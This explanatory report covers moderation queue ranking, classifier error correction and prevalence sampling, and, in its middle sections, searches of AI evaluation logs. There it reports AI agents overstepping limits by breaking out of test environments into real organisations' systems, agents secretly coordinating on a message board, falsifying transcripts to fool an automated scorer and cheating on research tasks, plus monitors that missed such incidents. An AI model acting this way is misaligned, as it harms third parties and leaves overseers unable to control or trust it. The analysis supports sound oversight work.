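The people who write the policy should decide how severe each kind of content is, because severity is a judgement about harm. Their categories usually give a rough order of severity already. Markov and colleagues separated hateful content that calls for violence from derogatory stereotypes, and found that such subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement among labellers. OpenAI divides biological content into weaponisation, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use, where "dual use" means research that could serve either medicine or an attack.

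The formula needs the ratios between severities, not just their order. Giving A a severity of 1 and B a severity of 20 means that the company would let 20 violations like A go unread to catch one like B. Policy staff may find it easier to say how many violations they would accept missing in such a trade-off than to pick a number from a scale. Their answer can change the ranking. For example, raising C's severity from 50 to 100 would put C at the top of the queue. If the company stores the severity table with a version number, an analyst can re-rank an old log when the numbers change.

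The same ratio affects which classifier to use. *Safety-Flag* compares moderators by this cost, where λ is the number of false alarms that would be as costly as one miss:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error when the benchmark counts misses and false alarms equally (λ = 1). OLMo-2-7B does better when harmful content makes up 5% or less of the total, and models that miss less do better when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm (λ = 10). For the classifier in the running example, false alarms add 0.00999 to the weighted error and misses add 0.0001 × λ, so a miss would have to count about 100 times as much as a false alarm for the two to contribute equally.

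Ranking one kind of harm higher in the queue pushes others down. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a queue that gave extra weight to posts about civic affairs, health and COVID. Reviewers covered more of those posts but fewer widely seen posts overall. A weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain on the chosen topics, with a modest loss of overall coverage.

### How urgency enters

On a social platform, delay in reviewing a violating post does harm because people keep viewing it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) lists three rankings that platforms use. One sorts posts by the probability of a violation alone. Another multiplies that probability by the views in the latest period, and a third multiplies it by the predicted views still to come.

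All three can waste reviews, because nobody knows in advance which posts will spread. In one of the paper's examples, a text post and a video arrive every period, and there is time to review only one item. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm per period for five periods. An unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos cause no harm and the other half cause 6 units per period for four more periods. Ranking by current harm or by expected future harm always puts the new video first, so nobody reviews the text posts, which together cause 10 units of harm per period.

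It is better to leave each video for one period and see whether it spreads. Waiting adds a loss of 3 units, but half of the videos then need no review, which frees half of the reviews for text posts. The average loss falls to 8 units per period.

The paper turns this into a usable formula:

priority = probability of a violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, up to a cap)

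The cap stops a probably harmless post from moving up the queue just because it might go viral. In simulations with real YouTube view histories and made-up violation probabilities, the formula prevented as much harm as existing rankings with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Gocmen and colleagues haven't reported results from a live queue.

View counts are little help in ranking conversations with an AI system, which usually have one reader. A conversation's urgency depends more on whether the account is still active and how far the user has got. OpenAI expects that a person trying to cause serious biological harm with its ChatGPT agent would need weeks or months of persistent use. If that is right, a review could still come in time if it takes two days, but probably not if it takes two months. An offline team also has to reach each record before its retention period ends.

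Waiting time can enter the formula directly. For reports that needed a quick answer, Makhijani and colleagues tested this rule:

priority = probability of escalation + α × a term that grows with time in the queue

Raising α reduced missed deadlines, but the cases most likely to need escalation waited longer. Without a term like this, a low-priority record can wait forever because more urgent ones keep arriving.

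### Two classifiers in sequence

A second, slower classifier can shorten the queue before people see it. Suppose it examines the 10,890 flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The queue shrinks to about 1,355 conversations, 855 of them violations, and precision rises from 8.3% to 63%. Overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second classifier drops 45 violations and can't recover the 100 that the first one missed.

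The gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. Two language models trained on similar data may both mistake the same crime novel for a murder plan, and studies of shared errors between models give reason to expect this. If the second classifier keeps half of the false flags, 5,850 records remain and precision is only 14.6%.

This table shows what happens when the team has time for 500 reviews and opens the records in random order:

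| Queue | Records | Precision | Violations found in 500 reviews | Records left unread | Violations left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second classifier | 10,890 | 8.3% | 41 | 10,390 | 859 |
| Second classifier keeps 5% of false flags | 1,355 | 63% | 316 | 855 | 539 |
| Second classifier keeps 50% of false flags | 5,850 | 14.6% | 73 | 5,350 | 782 |

For a single old log, the team would finish the queues in 22, 3 and 12 days. If a million new conversations arrived every day, the team would never finish any of the queues. Even the shortest would grow by 855 records a day, and the company would have to hire more reviewers or decide openly what to leave unread. A first pass can leave a lot of work even for software, as it did in Anthropic's search, where 9.2 million transcripts remained.

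The 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent gives error rates for both stages of OpenAI's biology monitoring. The fast classifier detected biological content with 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision on data resembling real traffic. The reasoning model identified the dangerous part with 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on a deliberately hard set that included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. The two recalls can't be multiplied to conclude that the system catches 80% of dangerous content, because they come from different test sets and the reasoning model would presumably do better on ordinary cases.

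Both stages run live and can block a reply. OpenAI then scans conversations for policy violations and has biothreat experts review some of the accounts. To test this review process, it sent two days of red-team traffic through it. Every red teamer active during that time ended up in the high-risk review queue, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the process catches persistent attackers. However, these were specialists whose job was to break the system, and a patient user who asks one careful question a week would be harder to spot.

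### Assigning records and measuring the queue

A reviewer can't judge the highest-ranked record if they can't read its language. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) summarises how Meta assigns records to reviewers. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that matches their skills and gives them the record with the highest review value in that queue. The reviewer keeps the post up, removes it, transfers it to another queue or returns it to the same queue.

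If the system always serves the most important queue first, reviewers may never reach the others. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with fixed shares, which gave 40% of assignments to a less valuable group of queues. Strict ranking achieved more when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, fixed shares did better because the two methods reached the remaining valuable cases in different orders.

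Queues slow down abruptly as reviewers' spare time runs out. In one simulation, reviewers had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work, and the average job took 189 seconds from arrival to decision. Reassigning one queue raised the workload to 1,653 hours while the available hours stayed the same. This 3% increase in work raised the average time to 1,343 seconds, about seven times as long.

The average time to review can be short even when severe cases wait for days. If reviewers settle 490 minor cases in an hour each and ten severe ones in three days each, the average is 2.4 hours. A team should therefore report the time to review severe cases separately. That figure still leaves out cases nobody has reviewed, such as a severe one that has sat unread for a month. The age of the backlog includes them, and is most useful when reported as the age of the oldest cases at each level of severity.

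Precision among the top k is the share of violations among the first k records in the queue. If ranking the 1,355 records puts 450 violations in the top 500, precision there is 90%, and the reviewers find 134 more violations than they would by reading 500 records in random order. But this measure favours sorting by probability. A team that judges its queue by precision alone will go back to reading cases like A, so it should also add up the severity of the violations it finds.

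None of these measures can show what the ranking undervalues, so some places in the queue have to go to records chosen at random, however low their priority. How often these turn up a violation depends on where the team draws them from. The 989,110 conversations that the first classifier left unflagged include 100 violations, so 25 random places a day would turn up one about every 400 days. The second classifier, in its better version, drops about 9,535 records that include 45 violations. The same 25 places there would turn up one every eight or nine days, which is often enough to notice if the second classifier starts discarding more than it should.

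### Language models as reviewers at large platforms

In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and more on AI. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools use large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports early tests in which these systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which an existing review team had caught.

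These figures come from Meta, which does not report how many posts were in the test or what share of violations both people and software missed. People will still make some decisions, including the final one when a user appeals against a disabled account.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to measure how much violating content users see. The model labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers did, at less than a tenth of the cost. On expert-labelled gold sets, its accuracy came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within 0.5%. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, so a wrong label doesn't remove anyone's post, but the same error rates would matter more in a queue that decides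 bans.

The averages also don't show how much results vary by model. Dobi and colleagues found double-digit gaps in recall between models, and therefore insist on a new gold-set test whenever the model changes. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), a comparison on video content for advertisers, found that Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded human recall in two categories. People were still more accurate overall, especially when the decision depended on context, and the paper suggests using AI as a first filter, followed by human review.

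Automated moderation still needs a human review queue, because people appeal its decisions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, or about 2,200 a day. It overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans, if both counts refer to bans from the same period. As with other appeals, the 0.4% is closer to a minimum for wrongful bans than to an error rate.

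### Tired reviewers and visible scores

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they open. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* also assumes this, because reviewers in its model observe the true severity of every post they see. Experiments outside moderation suggest that people are less accurate than this, and that the queue itself affects their accuracy.

Norman Mackworth, in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Rarity also makes people miss more. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained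 one, and 30% when only 1% did.

If moderators behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of violations in a queue with 8% precision than in one with 63%, and the largest share in the randomly chosen records. A team that uses those records to estimate how many violations its classifier misses would then underestimate the number.

Showing the reviewer a score can make their judgements less accurate when the score is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to below 50%.

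These studies used images in a laboratory or a clinic, and moderators reading text may be more or less suggestible. Meta's published comparison of AI with people doesn't settle this, because it gives no figures for people who can see an AI's score. Still, it would be surprising if the scores had no effect on moderators, since they work faster than radiologists and usually have less training.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* proposes giving reviewers only the hard cases. This saves their attention for cases that need judgement, but it might add to their strain because it also removes the easy cases that gave them a rest. A highlighted policy clause can mislead reviewers in the same way as a score, by drawing their attention away from a clause the model missed.

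Hiding the score from a random share of reviewers, as described earlier for labels, only partly solves the problem, because the order of the queue still hints at the score. Anyone who works from the top down soon learns that the first records of the morning are usually violations. The team can use the ranking to choose the day's 500 records, then shuffle all but the urgent ones. Shuffling also stops reviewers from always reaching the doubtful cases when they are most tired.

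Hidden test cases measure how much reviewers miss. If ten of the day's 500 places go to known violations from the gold set, the team has 200 test results after 20 working days. If reviewers caught 170 of them, their recall would be 85%, give or take 5 percentage points. Comparing results from the first and last hours of a shift would show the effect of fatigue, and comparing results with and without a visible score would show the effect of seeing the score. Both comparisons need more than a month of tests unless the effects are large.

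### Feeding verdicts back

A team can use reviewers' verdicts to retrain the classifier, recalibrate its scores and extend the gold set, but the classifier isn't always wrong when a reviewer disagrees with it. At Pinterest, experts examine widely seen items that the language model repeatedly marks as violations, and sort them by cause. If the policy was unclear, Pinterest rewords the policy and the prompt. New kinds of threat go to the enforcement team, and only real mistakes go into the gold set as false detections. Without this step, Pinterest would retrain the model to settle questions that the policy had left open.

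Reviewers' verdicts can also change while the content stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to the effect on labels of better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. A classifier recalibrated on the new verdicts would assign higher probabilities to the same posts, and nudity would move up the queue although users had posted no more of it.

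## Searching past evaluation runs for unnoticed incidents

Serious incidents can sit in old logs without the flag that would put them in a review queue. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection.

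Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied all the test environments. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed the break-ins.

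The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to the risk. All six runs took place in one supplier's environments, and if the total includes many runs from other environments, the rate in that supplier's must have been higher.

Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which a model chooses where to look, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

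Anthropic then ran the two-stage scan of 481 million transcripts described earlier. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team and many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

### Recall from rediscovered cases

Finding four known incidents out of four looks like perfect recall, but a mediocre scan could do the same by luck. A scan that catches 90% of incidents has a 66% chance of catching all four (0.9⁴). At 60% recall the chance is 13%, and at 47% it is 5%. The result therefore rules out a recall below 47% at the usual 95% confidence, and nothing higher. In general, when a scan finds all n known cases:

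lowest plausible recall = 0.05^(1/n)

| Known cases, all found again | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Counting runs instead of incidents would give seven known cases and a limit of 65%, provided the scan found every run. But the four runs against the same company were so similar that a scan that found one would probably find the rest, which makes them closer to one test than to four.

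Even 47% is generous, because the formula treats the known incidents as a random draw from all incidents. Earlier searches had found them, so they may be the kind that searches find easily. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the wide scan, and a program that looks for web addresses is bound to do well on incidents already known to involve the internet. If staff had adjusted the scan until it found all four, finding them again would be no evidence of recall.

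The lack of new incidents is evidence too. If recall really was 47% and the transcripts held five more incidents like the known ones, the scan would have missed all five only about 4% of the time (0.53⁵). If they held just one more, the scan would have missed it 53% of the time. So the transcripts are unlikely to contain many more incidents of the same kind, but one or two could easily remain. The calculation would not apply to a different kind of incident, for which recall could be close to zero.

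A company could measure recall better by planting staged incidents in the logs before a scan, without telling the scan's designers what the incidents look like. If the scan found all of 59 planted cases, that would support a claim of 95% recall for similar incidents. The cases would have to differ from one another to avoid the problem of the four similar runs. Anthropic has built simulated versions of the 2026 incidents to test newer models, and the harmful runs from those tests could serve as some of the planted cases.

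### Where an incident can drop out

The company's search can miss an incident because the transcript wasn't included, the first stage dropped it, or the second stage misjudged it. If the selection of transcripts and the two stages each kept 90% of incidents (an invented figure), the search would find 73% of them. The rediscovery test doesn't measure losses from the selection, because it covers only transcripts that were searched.

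The July search missed the January incident in this way. The figure of 141,006 depended on a judgement about which runs could have reached the internet, and that judgement was wrong. Searching 481 million transcripts makes such a gap less likely but doesn't prove that the set is complete. A company can check for gaps by comparing its transcripts with a separate list of runs, such as the billing records for the computers that ran them.

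The first stage, a wide scan, excluded about 472 million transcripts. A run in which a model damaged its developer's internal systems might contain no web address or public IP address, so the scan could have excluded it. This isn't a fault in the scan, because Anthropic was looking for internet access, but it means that "no others" doesn't rule out incidents of that kind. Random audits work well for more common violations but are of little use here. If the excluded transcripts contained ten incidents, a random sample of 100,000 would have a 0.2% chance of including one.

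The second stage has to flag very few harmless transcripts. If Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have 9,200 false alarms to read. That pushes a company to tell Claude to flag less, which makes it more likely to miss a real incident. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which are separate from this scan, would have missed one of the known incidents because they accepted the monitored model's account of its situation.

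The result also depends on where the company sets the threshold for severity. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes further cases from the transcript review that began in July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found to query the server behind a government property map while trying to work out where a photo was taken. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. These cases are milder than the four break-ins, so they don't contradict Anthropic's September statement, but that statement didn't mean the search had found nothing else.

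People can dismiss a correct flag or fail to escalate it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers dismissed some automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer than they should have been. According to a letter from US Representative Casar to Anthropic's chief executive (2026), OpenAI's own report acknowledges that an internal team saw its models communicating without permission in late May. Nobody escalated the finding, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

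### What one transcript can establish

Finding an incident doesn't explain it, because a transcript records only one outcome of a partly random process. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was a real company. The September analysis reran the model many times from the moment of recognition. The model backed off within ten further actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

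Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that in its hurry to disclose in July, it had made claims about the models' beliefs that were too strong.

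The reruns produced far more text than people could read, so Anthropic had language models grade them and couldn't check every grade by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between two versions of an experiment than in any single rate. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's website in about 69% of reruns. When Anthropic added a notice to the transcript that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%. If the grader had counted a fifth too many actions in both versions, the true rates would be about 57% and 19%, and the notice would still have cut the rate by two-thirds. This reasoning fails if the change also affects the grader. For instance, a notice forbidding access might make the grader quicker to call an action an attack.

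### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew that an incident had happened and had to work out what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describe six days of work at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up and used a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

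The investigators' conclusions depended on how OpenAI chose the transcripts. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set can't show what share of agents joined the attack, because it over-represents those that did. After the investigators raised this kind of limitation in drafts, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board, whatever else they had done, and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues then expanded and revised their report.

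They also checked how complete the new set was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a much stronger test than the four rediscovered incidents, because the sample was larger and came from a record separate from the transcripts. If they traced all 100 messages, the formula above would put the lower limit at 97%. But many transcripts were missing small parts, so the set contained only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

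Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts as closely would cost about $2.8 billion. Most of those transcripts are presumably much shorter, which would lower the cost, but Claude's review of them was still almost certainly less thorough.

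Wijk and colleagues doubt that their AI readers are reliable. One reader overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers noticed some of these errors only after a while and expect that others remain. They tried to check the work by hand, but the readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and single messages made little sense without context.

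The readers were also biased, often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. These errors don't average out over many transcripts, because they all make the agents look better.

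The most serious doubt is whether the readers were honest, because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the incident. It made up about 5% of the agents, and an unreleased research model made up nearly all the rest. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch their readers lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They still think the method was worthwhile, because a similar investigation without AI would have been impossible in the time available. That seems right for the broad course of events, which the investigators could check against the message board. It is less convincing for the anecdotes about what particular agents intended, because the investigators often had only a reader's summary.

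Checking is much easier when there are fewer records, as a smaller scan at Anthropic shows. Anthropic had Claude agents look for training methods that would reduce problems such as deception in other models. It then learned that the agents could cheat, for instance by extracting the test answers or reporting only favourable results. The company had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of this work, and the model found attempts at cheating in 39 of them (2.4%).

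A person could read all 39 and weed out any false alarms. Whether the scan missed any cheating is harder to tell. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Anthropic's argument is a plausible reason to expect high recall. To measure recall, people would have to read some of the 1,561 transcripts that the model did not flag, which is manageable at this scale.

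### Altered transcripts

All of these searches rely on transcripts showing what happened. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, just over 7% of the total, so that the recorded command or output differed from the real one. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, and they wanted to mislead it.

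The investigators found only small test alterations, all easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they note that skilled tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. They think it unlikely that they missed a major case, because invisible tampering is far more sophisticated than these crude tests and they would have expected to see attempts in between.

The count of 96 is a minimum, because the classifier that searched all of the transcripts missed several alterations that the investigators knew about, including some by the agent that started the message board. This failed rediscovery test is more informative than Anthropic's successful one. It proves that the count is too low, whereas Anthropic's result of four out of four was consistent with recall anywhere from 47% to 100%.

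The 7% also applies only to agents that used the message board, which excludes most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments. Such figures depend heavily on the definition used. The investigators report that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50%.

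Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, since a classifier can interpret every line of a false transcript correctly and still be wrong about the run. The company needs a second record that the agent can't reach, such as network logs stored outside the test environment. It can then compare that record with the transcript and have a person review any mismatch.

### Months without detection

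Anthropic said the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July took place in April. In his letter of 2 September, Casar criticised the company for failing to detect it for about three months. He argued that nothing in Anthropic's replies suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked which models, dates and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had collected and reviewed network logs, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

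The criticism is largely fair. Once Anthropic looked, it found three incidents within a day, so the delay came from not searching rather than from any great difficulty in finding them. The company accepted in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In August it said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

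Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The four incidents involved seven runs. A company that reviews a random 1% of its runs has a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven. With a 10% sample, the chance is 52%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the incident. Sampling can estimate how often a common problem occurs, but to find an event that happens in only a handful of runs, a company has to scan every run, at least with a first stage that uses little compute.

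Anthropic has since added a live classifier that stops a run and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Offline monitoring now covers nearly all the work AI agents do inside the company. Anthropic is also tightening the rules for dismissing a flag as a false positive, and it requires outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously.

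It also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In the runs that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Near misses like these are useful because they are more common than serious incidents, which gives analysts more known cases for testing a search, and because the company can fix the fault before it does damage.

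METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations and announced in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed account. Readers cannot judge how much such a result rules out without knowing how many runs the scan covered, what method it used, and how well that method detected known cases.

METR has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems for safety reviews as its own employees. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators had to request each dataset, and OpenAI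 set the dates they could examine. If METR's access at Anthropic extends to the full archive, it could run its own search over the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside.

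## Estimating how often violations occur

A search like Anthropic's ends with a list of incidents. To tell whether violations are common, or becoming more so, a company needs a rate for the whole log, including the violations nobody found. The share of records that a classifier flags isn't that rate, because it adds the harmless records flagged by mistake to the violations the classifier catches:

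measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

In the running example, the first part is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09%, and the second is 0.01 × 0.999, or 0.999%. The classifier therefore gives a rate of 1.089%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

The measured rate is also a poor guide to changes in the true rate. If violations doubled to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise only to 1.178%. It would rise slightly more, to 1.189%, if users behaved as before but the false positive rate increased from 1% to 1.1%.

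False flags raise the measured rate and misses lower it. According to Dobi and colleagues, the two effects cancel when prevalence equals the false positive rate ÷ (1 − recall + false positive rate), which is 9.1% for the classifier in the running example. The measured rate is too high at any lower prevalence, and most violations are far rarer than 9.1%.

### Correcting for known error rates

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

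prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. In the running example, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), which is exactly 0.1%.

The answer is exact only because the example supplies the exact false positive rate. In practice analysts estimate that rate from a gold set, and a small mistake is enough to ruin the result:

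| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

The correction subtracts one number from another that is almost the same size, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. A mistake about recall changes the estimate much less. Assuming 80% recall instead of 90% would give 0.11%.

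Estimating the false positive rate precisely takes many labels. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless records to estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. Narrowing that to 0.02 points, which would put prevalence between about 0.08% and 0.12%, would take about 950,000 labels. That is nearly the whole log, so they could count the violations directly instead. Dobi and colleagues plan their checks around the number of harmless items for the same reason.

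*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected estimate with a confidence interval, and describes how to allocate the labelled examples to make the interval narrower. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs from different reviewers' reports on scientific papers into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then recalculated the correction 10,000 times, each time with a new random draw of papers and slightly different error rates, to measure how much the estimate varied. This was sensible because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

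When the measured rate fell below the false positive rate, the analysis set the corrected figure to zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that a negative prevalence is meaningless, so some rule like this is hard to avoid. But a zero produced this way means only that any violations were too few to distinguish from the false flags. If a company sets negative estimates to zero every week and then averages the results, the average will be too high, because the negative values no longer offset overestimates from other weeks.

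Correcting for a classifier's errors can't recover the true violation rate when the measured rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction would have given a rate of zero or less however many defects there were.

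The language model behind that system had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the pass-or-fail check did not use the notes and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken hard-coded rule. Testing only the language model would have greatly overestimated recall, so recall has to be measured across the whole process, from the record to the published count.

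Error rates measured on one set of records may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a judge on two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's recall minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In simulations with a gap of 0.3, applying one model's error rates to both made the comparison less accurate than leaving the judge's results uncorrected. A company takes a similar risk if it uses error rates from last year's log on this year's, or from English conversations on Polish ones.

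Fiedler suggests checking this measure before trusting a correction. This is useful, but a good score isn't enough when violations are rare. The classifier in the running example scores 0.89, yet an error of 0.1 percentage points still makes its corrected estimate negative.

### Sampling instead of counting flags

A company can avoid the classifier's error rates by having people label a random sample. A sample of 10,000 conversations from the running example should contain about ten violations. If it contains exactly ten, the true prevalence is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. To estimate prevalence to within 10% of its true value, people would have to label about 384,000 conversations, because nearly all of them would be harmless.

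Pinterest's system for measuring violations, which Dobi and colleagues describe, uses a classifier to spend those labels better without letting it decide what counts as a violation. The company measures the share of views that go to violating content. For each item that anyone viewed that day, the system takes a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. It then calculates a weight:

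weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Popular items with high scores are much more likely to be sampled, but the small constant gives even items with a score of zero some chance.

A separate language model then labels each sampled item according to the written policy, without using the risk score. Before Pinterest uses a model and prompt for a new measurement, it compares their results with the majority vote of three human labellers and requires the difference to stay within a limit set for that policy. Afterwards, people keep labelling a random part of the daily sample, and the company retests the model on updated gold sets.

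The sample contains far too many high-risk items, so the last step is to undo that:

prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ p) ÷ sum of (views ÷ p)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 for anything else. Dividing by p means that an item with ten times the chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. The confidence interval comes from how much the individual draws vary:

95% interval = prevalence ± 1.96 × √(variance of e ÷ number of draws) ÷ average of (views ÷ p)

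Here e is (views ÷ p) × (label − prevalence), calculated for each draw. An invented day with 100 million views, two kinds of item and 10,000 draws shows how this works:

| | High-risk items | Low-risk items |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 2 million | 98 million |
| Risk score | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Draws | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations found | 500 | 2 |
| Views that each draw represents | 400 | 19,600 |
| Estimated violating views | 200,000 | 39,200 |

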